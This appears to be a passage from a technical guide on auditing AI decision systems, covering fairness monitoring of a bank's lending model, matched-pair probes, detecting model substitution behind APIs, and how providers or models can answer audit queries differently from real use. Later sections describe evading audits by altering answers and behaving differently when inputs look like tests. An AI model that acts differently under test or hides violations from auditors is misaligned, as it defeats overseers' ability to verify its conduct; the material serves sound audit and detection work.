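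In a related result, Gupta and colleagues found that the violation rate usually fell when they distorted images more severely. They suspect that the distorted images had moved outside the radius, so a changed label no longer counted as a violation. Similarly, an unusual loan applicant can't trigger an alarm, however the bank treats her, if the log contains no similar person. To find out how the model would treat her twin, a tester has to create a matched pair.

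### What the decision log leaves out

More applicants make an interval narrower, but they do not supply facts that the bank never observed.

**Outcomes for refused applicants.** Equal opportunity depends on who would have repaid, and the bank learns this only about people who got a loan. Cano and colleagues point out that the classical machine-learning setting assumes the true outcome becomes known whatever the decision. In the earlier example, the bank sees that 560 borrowers in group A and 480 in group B repaid, but it doesn't know how many of the 400 and 460 people it refused would have repaid. Of the group A applicants who would have repaid, the bank approved 100% if none of those it refused would have repaid, and 58% if all of them would have. For group B the range is 51% to 100%. The equal-opportunity gap could therefore be anywhere from −42 to 49 percentage points, and a log a hundred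 times larger with the same proportions would give the same range.

The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, but some would default, which would cost the bank money and harm the borrowers. Even for loans it normally approves, the bank may not learn of a default until two years later, by which time it may have replaced the model.

**Unrecorded attributes.** The monitor can't compare rates between groups without a record of each applicant's group. Baumeister and colleagues note that fairness monitoring often needs sensitive demographic data, and they want to add privacy protection to FairMon for that reason. A bank that never asked about ethnicity could guess it from names or postcodes, but wrong guesses mix the groups. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the true approval rates are 60% and 54%, and the guess is wrong for 20%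 of each group, regardless of the decision. The monitor measures rates of 58.8% and 55.2%, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 6, so a violation looks like compliance. More data only narrows the interval around the wrong number. If the errors are related to creditworthiness, as they may well be with postcodes, the guess can also exaggerate the gap.

A group of only 100 applicants is too small to measure a gap precisely, the same problem the bank has with a 10% sample of its log. Even if the other group were very large, the observed gap would have to be about 15 points before the confidence interval ruled out compliance with a 5-point limit. Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. Splitting 2,000 applicants by two sexes, five age bands and ten regions leaves an average of 20 in each group, with margins of error of about 22 points. Testing all 100 groups at the 95% level would also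 produce about five false findings even if the bank treated everyone equally.

FairMon lets its user set a "prior", an expected rate towards which the monitor pulls its estimate while data are scarce. With a prior of 50% given the same weight as 20 applicants, three approvals out of four would produce an estimate of 54% instead of 75%. This prevents alarms over a handful of decisions, but it also delays detection of a real difference. For a group with only four applicants a year at the bank, the delay could last many years.

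## Sending test inputs to a live system

When the log contains nobody similar to an unusual loan applicant, the bank can write the missing application itself and submit it as a probe. An input is a probe if it meets three conditions:

- Whoever runs the monitor chose to send it, and it would not otherwise have reached the system at that moment.
- It goes to the deployed system, with the same instructions, tools and data that customers get.
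- The monitor judges the response against a property.

### Three borderline cases

Yesterday's loan applications become probes if the bank sends them to its live scoring model a second time, even though customers wrote them. They are not probes if the bank runs them through a copy of the model, because the copy is not used to decide anyone's loan.

OpenAI replays past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. It analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forecasts were much better than the alternatives for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally can't do the same because the conversations are private.

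Submitting a fictitious customer's loan application to a bank's live queue tests the whole system. The application goes through the same identity check, scoring model and loan officer as any other, so the result includes any human override, which a direct request to the scoring model would miss. But a credit bureau has no record of a fictitious person, and the bank may refuse every test application for that reason alone. In that case, submitting matched pairs of applicants who differ only in sex can't show whether the bank treats men and women differently.

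The bank can also ask its agent to explain a decision, such as refusing a refund. The question meets all three conditions, but the answer is evidence only about what the agent tells people. A language model writes its explanation as new text, which may have little to do with what caused the refusal. To find the cause, the bank would do better to change one fact in the request and see whether the agent still refuses.

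### What a copy leaves out

Engineers often test changes on a staging system, which copies the live one but serves no customers. Even with identical code and weights, the copy usually lacks the live system's traffic, its current customer records, its connections to outside services and the employees who can overrule it. An agent that works well with 50 invented accounts may disclose the wrong balance when two real customers share a name.

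A copy of the system may also run on different hardware from the live one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure faults intermittently made Anthropic's Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company runs Claude on three kinds of processor, each of which needs its own optimisations, so tests on a copy that used only one kind could have missed some of the faults.

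Testers who use a copy instead of the live system can't harm real customers. They can also test the complaint rule in a minute by moving the copy's clock forward 30 days, rather than waiting 30 days as they would with a live probe.

### From housing tests to language models

Researchers developed matched-pair tests to detect discrimination by people. In a housing test, two trained testers, for example one Black and one white, visit the same estate agent, state the same income and make the same request. Each records which homes the agent offers. The US housing department ran a national study of this kind in 1977. One weakness is that two testers always differ in more than race, such as in how they speak and dress.

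Employment researchers avoided this by sending letters instead of people. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes this method, called a correspondence audit. Researchers submit résumés that are equivalent in every respect relevant to the job but signal a different sex, race or other protected characteristic, and compare the responses. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes both studies and applies the same design to language models.

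Models are easier to test than employers. Researchers who sent résumés to employers had to vary the wording, because an employer who received two identical résumés would become suspicious. A model that handles each request separately can't compare the two, so testers can send it résumés that differ only in the name.

### Working through the matched-applicant rule

To test its rule that applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision, the bank could proceed as follows:

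1. It collects realistic applications that cover its range of customers, with extra ones near the approval cut-off.
2. It copies each application and changes only the applicant's sex.
3. It submits both versions in random order, through the same channel and to the same model version.
4. It records every discordant pair, meaning a pair whose members get different decisions.

Applications near the cut-off matter most. If the model takes 2 points off a woman's score, only women within 2 points of the cut-off lose a loan because of it. The bank should compare the scores as well as the decisions. A difference in scores alone does not violate the rule, but it shows that sex affects the model's scoring.

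The bank's scoring model always gives the same score to the same application, so a single discordant pair proves a violation. Finding none in a random sample only limits how common they are likely to be. If a share p of all possible pairs is discordant, the chance that n random pairs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 pairs and 5% for 3,000. So if the bank tests 3,000 random pairs and none are discordant, it can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1 pair in 1,000 is discordant. This limit applies only to the kind of applications from which the bank drew the pairs.

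#### When the answers vary by chance

Now suppose the bank has a language model assess the applications, and its answers vary. If the model approves every application with a probability of 50%, half of all pairs will be discordant even though sex has no effect. The bank then has to look at the direction of the differences. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the man gets the loan, and c the number in which only the woman does. If sex has no effect, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

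χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the candidate with a white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with a Black-sounding name in 443. McNemar's test statistic, with the continuity correction, is therefore (953 − 443 − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The number of pairs the bank needs depends on the size of the real gap and on how often twins get different decisions. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap in a single test at the 5% level, it needs roughly:

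| Real gap in approval rates | Pairs needed if 6% are discordant | Pairs needed if 50% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,700 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 190 | 1,600 |

When each approval is a coin toss, as in the last column, the twins' decisions are no more alike than those of two unpaired applicants, so pairing gains nothing.

Testers often reduce the noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) points out that this does not make the answers fully repeatable. If customers use the model at a higher temperature, the test also no longer covers the system they use. The bank can instead measure the noise by submitting some applications twice without changing them.

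An overall count can hide effects that cancel out. If the model favours men among full-time applicants and women among part-time applicants, b and c may be equal. The bank can count b and c separately for each type of applicant, or send the same pair many times and compare the two approval rates.

### Two recent audits

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 6,000 real US job advertisements. For each advertisement, they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had identical education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

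GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. The models from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two of the smaller gaps were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 14 models. A bank therefore has to check for a gap in either direction and can't assume that an audit of one model applies to the next.

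Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on lending, hiring and medical triage. They used 12 fictitious files for each field and paired every file with 40 names, each signalling a sex and one of four racial groups. Five current models processed 40,726 requests in total. Depending on the request, the model rated a file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four candidates.

None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. To find out what the method could detect, the researchers planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. For lending, the ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one an earlier study reported.

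The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as any demographic difference. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 positions on average, so a tester who always listed the man first could mistake this for a preference for men. The researchers also nearly reported a false effect when they reworded the instructions. Black names seemed to score 0.32 lower, but the two groups had received different files. On the same files, the difference was 0.01. If one request in a pair fails, the bank should discard both, so that it still compares the groups on the same files.

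Both audits tested the models with short prompts. A bank's own system combines a model with instructions, customer data and staff, so the bank still has to test that system.

### How a second difference spoils a pair

A matched pair is useful only if its members differ in only one attribute. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names signal social class as well as race. If the bank changes "Charlotte" to "Wayne", the model may react to class rather than sex. Using many names for each sex reduces this problem, as does checking how much decisions vary between names of the same sex.

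Other parts of the file can reveal the attribute. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and work in which the prose of anonymised résumés revealed the applicant's group. Suppose a loan file mentions maternity leave. If the tester changes only the field for sex, the twin is a man on maternity leave, and the model may react to the contradiction. If the tester also deletes the mention of leave, the twins differ in work history as well as sex.

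Testing pairs that differ only in sex can miss a model's reliance on a proxy, an attribute closely linked to sex. Suppose the scoring model ignores sex but marks down anyone with a career break, and most applicants with such breaks are women. Every pair then complies with the rule, as with the model that used only income, because both twins have the same break. The bank could create pairs that differ only in the career break, but it must decide whether a break is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan before it can call the result a violation.

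### Rules that customers rarely trigger

Suppose three customers a month withdraw their consent to ads and then ask about mortgages. The log would take years to show whether the agent reliably respects the withdrawal. A scenario probe creates the situation on purpose with a scripted series of inputs:

1. A fictitious customer opts in to ads.
2. She withdraws her consent.
3. A week later, she asks the agent about mortgage rates.
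4. For the next 30 days, the monitor checks her inbox against the withdrawal formula.

If the agent sends a forbidden ad in 10% of such cases, the bank needs 29 independent runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one. It should also vary the script. Four languages, three channels and five products give 60 combinations, but 20 well-chosen scripts can cover every pair of values from different categories. These scripts would include a mortgage question in Turkish, so they could reveal a fault that affects only such questions, but they could miss one that also requires the customer to use the phone app.

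#### Letting earlier answers guide later questions

In adaptive probing, each result helps determine the next test input. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the scoring model sets a higher income threshold for women. It takes one file, sets the income to the middle of the range from €20,000 to €84,000, and submits it. If the model approves the application, the threshold is in the lower half of the range; otherwise it is in the upper half. Seven such steps narrow the range to €500.

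If the bank does this once for a man and once for an otherwise identical woman, 14 probes can distinguish a threshold of €40,000 from one of €41,500. With random incomes across the same range, only about 2% of matched pairs would fall between the two thresholds, and the bank would need nearly 130 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. This method works only if a higher income never hurts an applicant and the model gives the same answer every time.

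When testing an agent, a person or another language model can follow up on a suspicious reply. If the agent reveals the last four digits of someone's account number, the tester can ask for the rest. But because these adaptive probes concentrate on weak points, they don't show how common violations are. If 30 of 100 such probes cause a violation, the rate among ordinary customers could still be 1 in 10,000. To estimate that rate, the bank needs a random sample of customer conversations.

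### Detecting a changed or substituted model

To check the approved-version rule, the bank can compare the rented model's current answers with answers it saved on the day of approval. This can show whether the model has changed since. To test whether the supplier ever provided the promised model, the bank needs a trusted copy for comparison, so the developer must usually have published the weights.

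Asking the model to identify itself does not work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For*, found that models named only their family and developer. They gave reliable answers about technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could usually make one model claim to be another. Comparing answers word for word does not work either. The researchers sent 100 questions to commercial services and to the same models on their own machines, with random word choice switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Practical tests therefore compare many answers statistically.

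#### Two-sample tests on outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of text, A from a reference and B from the service under test:

1. They choose 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage to continue.
2. They collect an average of 10 continuations per prompt from each source, each up to 50 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word.
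3. For every two continuations of the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. They compute a distance: the average count within A, plus the average within B, minus twice the average between A and B.
5. They shuffle the texts between A and B many times and recompute the distance. If few shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

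Suppose two texts from A share 20 positions on average, two texts from B share 22, and a text from A and a text from B share 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. If both sources served the same model, the distance would be close to 0.

In simulations, this test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against models with a watermark or with quantised weights, which a provider stores less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) that claimed to serve Meta's Llama models. Eleven deviated from the published weights, some by more than a completely different model would have.

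A provider can weaken the test by replacing the model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues sent 20% of requests to a quantised version of the model, the test flagged the replacement about as often as it would flag a model that hadn't been replaced.

#### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the service, but they also need a trusted copy of the model:

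1. They send the service 100 prompts from real chat conversations and collect one answer to each.
2. For each prompt, they generate 100 answers with the trusted copy.
3. They score every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. The trusted copy ranks all possible tokens at each position, with rank 1 for the most likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks.
4. They find the percentile of the service's answer among the 100 reference answers. If its score is higher than 37 of them, the percentile is 0.37.
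5. They test whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if both models are the same.

For example, ranks of 1, 1 and 4 give a score of (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3, or about 0.46. If most of the service's answers score above the 90th percentile, its model often produces words to which the trusted copy assigns low probability.

The researchers averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from 0% to 100%. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for heavily quantised (4-bit) models but only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit ones, so the test misses most mild quantisation. For hidden instructions that remove a model's safety restrictions, the average was 0.86 to 0.90. Formatting also affected this test less than the two-sample test, which flagged one service every time only because the service left out the space at the start of each answer.

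#### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token it could choose. Some services return the logarithms of the largest ones, called log-probabilities, along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes:

1. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities.
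2. They repeat this 10 times, because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same.
3. They do the same later and average each token's log-probability for both dates.
4. They take the average absolute difference over all tokens and use shuffling, as in the two-sample test, to judge whether it is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −2.40 to −0.62, −1.10 and −2.38. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.02, which average 0.08. That is a clear change if the same model normally varies by 0.01, but not if it varies by 0.10.

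In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method gave a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the two-sample test. It could detect even a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Cai and colleagues report that Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service did not return them in March 2025.

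For the rest, the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues offers a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the answer switches between them even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one answer disappears. If the tie is even, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same answer three times in a row, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so for all of five such prompts. The researchers found usable prompts on 73–78% of 131 endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The provider's public change log confirmed one of these, in which a completely different model had replaced the old one.

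#### What honest providers change

Honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties or added instructions, and a test with a single fixed reference can wrongly flag these differences as model substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated versions of the two-sample and rank-based tests to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, neither recalibrated test had any power to detect a provider that replaced the model in 10% of cases.

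The company's own method first corrects for shifts that affect all answers, then counts the individual answers that still look unusual for the claimed model. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. It detected nothing in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

The next table compares the methods. The detection figures come from different experiments and measure different things, so they don't give a ranking.

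| Method | What it needs | Answers per check | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | About 250 | 77.4% median power against quantised or watermarked models | Under $1 per check |
| Rank-based test | A trusted copy | 100 | Average power of 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit models | 100 requests, plus 10,000 answers from the copy |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10, one token each | 91.5% chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one | $0.14 a year, hourly |
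| Border inputs | Prompts with tied answers | 15, one token each | About 90% on the same measure | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| *API-TAIL* | The published weights | 200 | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups | Under $0.16, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor |

#### A detected change is not yet a violation

Sensitive tests also react to new processors, server software and altered instructions. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish these from new weights. Its developers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, found 37 suspected changes and asked some of the providers about them. Two providers did not reply, and two would not give details.

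Whether a change violates the approved-version rule depends on what the bank approved. If it approved certain weights, moving the model to new processors complies, even if some answers change. If it approved the weights together with a set of instructions, editing those instructions is a violation. The bank may have made the edit itself, so it should check its release records before accusing the developer.

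An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year, so the bank should use a much stricter threshold and repeat any test that raises an alarm. If the change persists, the bank can ask the developer for the version record and rerun its matched pairs and scenario probes. Whatever the developer replies, those tests may show that the new version violates other rules.

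### What probes do to the live system

The system logs probes together with real applications. Suppose the bank has approved 480 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, a gap of 6 points that violates its 5-point limit. It then submits 200 matched pairs with weak finances, and the model refuses them all. The log now shows approvals for 480 of 1,200 men and 420 of 1,200 women, or 40% and 35%. The gap is now exactly 5 points, so the log no longer shows a violation. If the bank later trains a new model on these records, the invented applicants will influence that model too.

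Live probes can also trigger real actions. An approved application may reserve money or produce a binding contract, and a credit check may leave an entry in a bureau's files. If employees spend 15 minutes on each of 200 fictitious complaints, they lose 50 hours, and real customers wait longer. All this can cost the bank far more than the requests to the model. The bank should therefore decide in advance where each probe stops, for example just before the payment, although the steps after that point will remain untested.

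Outsiders face legal limits as well. Vadlamani and colleagues report that outside researchers and civil-society groups typically test a system's inputs and outputs, but a company's terms of use may forbid automated requests or false accounts. In a 2020 case about researchers who wanted to test job sites with fictitious profiles, a US federal court held that violating such terms is not in itself a crime under the federal computer-fraud law, though a company can still close the account or sue. Testing lending systems is riskier because US law makes it a crime to knowingly lie on a loan application to a federally insured bank, so an outside auditor should get the bank's written permission first.

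The bank must be able to find every probe afterwards. It can keep a separate register of each fictitious customer's number, the time of each probe, and the emails, complaint files and contracts that resulted. The live system should not have access to the register, since it might then treat the probes differently from other inputs. Auditors face the same task when they run an invented customer or branch through a company's live accounts, a technique they call an integrated test facility.

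With the register, the bank can exclude the probes from its approval rates and training data, cancel any contracts and ask the credit bureau to correct its files. It should leave the original records in the log, because deleting them would break the hash chain. It should also give an outside party the register's hash code before it sends the probes. Otherwise an employee who discovered a real violation could add that customer to the register and pass the violation off as a test.

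## When a system answers tests differently from real use

Every probe relies on the system treating it as it would treat the same input from a customer. If the bank's scoring model approves both applications in a matched pair, that is evidence about real applicants only if the model would also have approved both applications had real applicants submitted them.

Test results may not reflect real use if a provider recognises an auditor's queries and answers them differently from other queries. The same problem can arise without any intent on the provider's part, if the model behaves differently when an input looks like a test.

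*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found, instead of checking advertisers systematically. The library therefore looked cleaner to the regulators than it was.

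### The Volkswagen precedent

The best-known case of a product behaving differently under test is Volkswagen's diesel cars. US regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory.

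The cars contained software that detected the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. The cars would have passed further laboratory tests too. The road test exposed the difference because it measured the same cars in normal driving conditions.

Some difference between road and laboratory results is normal, since real driving involves hills, traffic and cold weather. Exceeding the limit by 20% on the road would have proved little, but the Jetta exceeded it by a factor of 15. That was much harder to explain, especially as the third car, a BMW, stayed within the limit on most routes.

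The measurements did not show why emissions were high. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but emissions were still high in later road tests. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

### Why one interface is not enough

Suppose an outside auditor checks whether the bank follows its approval-rate rule, which allows a gap of 5 percentage points. The auditor sends applications from 500 men and 500 women through an interface that the bank built for audits. The live model would approve 240 of the men (48%) and 185 of the women (37%), a gap of 11 points. But the bank changes 30 of the women's refusals to approvals before it returns the answers. The auditor sees rates of 48% and 43%, a gap of 5 points, which the rule allows.

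Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, a paper they have since revised, prove that such an auditor cannot detect the change. The argument needs five premises:

1. The auditor sees only the answers that come through this one interface.
2. The bank can tell the auditor's queries from customers' applications and can return any answers it likes.
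3. The bank knows the rule and its limit.
4. At least one set of answers to these queries complies with the rule.
5. The auditor has no other knowledge of how the model should answer.

Because the bank knows the rule and a compliant set of answers exists, it can return that set. An honest bank whose model approves 215 of the 500 women could return the same 1,000 answers. The auditor's verdict can depend only on the queries and answers, so any procedure must give both banks the same verdict, either clearing the dishonest bank or condemning the honest one. Sending more queries does not help, because the dishonest bank can alter more answers.

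The proof does not show that auditing is hopeless. Each of the remedies that researchers have proposed removes or weakens one of the premises.

### Knowing roughly what the answers should be

An auditor usually knows something about the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues give the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers. A competent model should get most of them right, so the auditor becomes suspicious if too many of the provider's answers are wrong.

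The auditor could test the bank's model on 1,000 past applicants whose repayment record is known. If good models get about 150 of them wrong, the auditor might allow up to 180 errors to avoid accusing an honest bank. A bank whose real answers contain 150 errors could then alter 30 answers without the auditor noticing, because the total would be at most 180.

The method assumes that every honest model stays within the threshold and that the provider does not know which answers the auditor would find plausible. A provider that does know can pass both checks by returning plausible answers that also comply, if any exist. Public data sets are therefore unsuitable. The method also fails if the auditor's correct answers show no gap between the groups, because answers altered to close the gap then don't look suspicious. In that case, the paper's formula gives a detection probability of zero.

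The researchers simulated audits with US census data and photographs of celebrities. A provider could typically hide a difference of 10 to 20 points between two groups. When the researchers increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the difference that a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of four set-ups. The task in that set-up was to recognise whether the person in a photograph was smiling, which is easy enough for the auditor to set a strict threshold. Predicting who will repay a loan is harder, so the bank's auditor would probably have to tolerate more errors.

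### Checking some answers against live ones

The auditor can do much better by obtaining live decisions on some of the same applications without the bank's knowledge. For example, customers could share the decisions they received. The auditor then submits these applications among the others and checks whether the audit interface returns the same decisions.

Suppose the auditor has live answers for a random 50 of the 1,000 applications, and the bank has altered 30. The first verified answer has a 970 in 1,000 chance of being unaltered. If it is, the next has a 969 in 999 chance, and so on. The chance that all 50 are unaltered is

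(970/1000) × (969/999) × … × (921/951) ≈ 0.21

so the auditor has about a 79% chance of catching at least one altered answer. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 94 verified answers.

The bank has to alter more answers to hide a larger violation. Godinot and colleagues prove that the minimum number is the excess over the limit times the size of the smaller group. The bank's 11-point gap exceeds the limit by 6 points and its smaller group has a size of 500, so it must alter at least 0.06 × 500 = 30 answers.

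| Real gap, in points | Answers the bank must alter | Chance that 50 verified answers include an altered one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 23% |
| 8 | 15 | 54% |
| 11 | 30 | 79% |
| 15 | 50 | 93% |

The check is weaker when a group is small. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants were women, the bank could hide the 11-point gap by changing 6 answers, and the chance of detecting the changes would fall from 79% to 27%.

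The verified cases must also look like the rest. Godinot and colleagues allow for this with the approximation

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where m of the n answers are altered, k are verified, and q is the probability that the provider does not recognise a verified case. With q at 1, the formula gives 78% for the 30 altered answers, slightly below the exact figure. With q at 0.8, it gives 70%.

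A single mismatch proves alteration only if the live system always gives the same answer to the same application and the bank has not changed the model in the meantime.

### When the second source is imperfect

The revised paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues deals with sources that do not match exactly. For instance, an audit interface may have a field for sex while the public application form shows only a name. The auditor then has to guess the sex from the name before comparing the two sources. In the paper's experiments, these guesses were right 94.2% of the time.

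With that accuracy, about 5.8% of comparisons, or roughly 7 out of 127, disagree even if the provider is honest. An honest provider would produce 13 or more disagreements less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can treat that many as a sign of alteration. Allowing for honest errors makes small alterations hard to detect. If the bank had altered 3% of its answers, the test would detect it only about 28% of the time, compared with about 98% for 127 exact comparisons.

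However, a provider with a serious violation cannot get by with a few alterations, because it would still fail the fairness test. The paper's main theorem combines the two tests. It measures fairness as a ratio, following a US rule of thumb for hiring under which one group's success rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Let a be the real approval rate for men and b the lower rate for women. If the provider changes a share γ of the women's refusals to approvals, their rate rises to b + γ(1 − b). Ignoring sampling error, the smallest share that produces a passing ratio is

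γ₀ = (0.8a − b) / (1 − b)

The paper's closed formula for this threshold gives a negative value, but the version used here follows from an earlier step in the proof. With real approval rates of 50% and 30%, γ₀ is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%.

A provider can pass the fairness test only by altering γ₀ or more, and an auditor with one interface cannot detect that it has done so. According to the theorem, the auditor should therefore make enough comparisons to have, say, a 95% chance of detecting alteration at exactly γ₀. Larger alterations cause more disagreements, so the auditor is at least as likely to detect them.

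The researchers tested this on a simulated platform that predicted people's income from US census data. Its real ratio was 0.24, far below 0.8, and it had to alter 32% of its negative answers about women to look fair. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, it had a 70% chance of detecting the changes. Using about 340 raised the chance to 100% but left fewer queries for estimating the ratio.

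The auditor must get the expected rate of honest disagreements from an independent source, such as a census. The test is provably useless if the provider can influence that rate. The public interface must also handle the auditor's queries like any other customer's.

During the 2024 European elections, researchers making this kind of comparison found that data from TikTok's official data interface differed significantly from what its public interface showed. As with Volkswagen's cars, such a difference calls for an explanation but does not show whether anyone intended it. Ordinary errors in a data interface can also cause such differences.

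### Hiding which queries count

Another approach is to keep the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use. Godinot and colleagues published a protocol for this in August 2026:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic code, so it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor picks a random sample and fetches only those answers. A technique called private information retrieval prevents the provider from learning which ones they are.
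4. The auditor computes the gap from the sample and compares any verified answers.

The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which helps to protect the provider's trade secrets. But the provider now has to make the whole candidate set look compliant, not just the answers the auditor sees, and leave some margin in case the random sample is worse than average.

The next table shows how well this worked in simulations in which a provider tried to hide half of its gap and the auditor had 50 verified answers. The researchers assumed that the provider would fail to recognise a verified case 80% of the time.

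| Data set and groups compared | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden sample | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults, by sex | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| US criminal reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The candidate sets were twice as large as the samples, so making four times as many alterations about doubled the share of altered answers. The protocol made little difference on the hate-speech data, where the gap was under 1 point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases. The figures assume that the provider wants an 80% chance of passing. A provider that accepted a bigger risk of failing would alter fewer answers and be less likely to be detected.

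Fetching one answer from a 128-megabyte database took 28 milliseconds, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. The regulator does need the power to impose the protocol. The candidate set must also resemble the provider's real customers, or good answers on it will be weak evidence of how the provider treats everyone else.

### Changes after the audit

A provider may answer every query from an auditor honestly and then replace its model. Because the auditor can repeat those queries, the new model has to give the same answers to them, but it may answer other queries differently. How much could the gap change?

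How much a system can change its other answers while keeping its audited answers the same depends partly on the type of model. A simple formula that fits the audited answers cannot differ much elsewhere. In 2022, Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang showed that an auditor who knows the type of model can sometimes choose queries that limit such changes more than random queries would. But they also proved that the benefit of choosing queries this way is too hard to compute in general, and they tested their method only on linear models and small data sets.

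Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that the advantage disappears for a model flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. No choice of queries then does better than random sampling. The range of gaps that remain possible is

2 − (audited share of group A + audited share of group B)

where 2 stands for the full range, from −100 to +100 points. If the auditor has tested 10% of the men and 10% of the women, the range is 1.8, or 180 points. The model might approve every remaining man and refuse every remaining woman, or the reverse, without contradicting a single audited answer.

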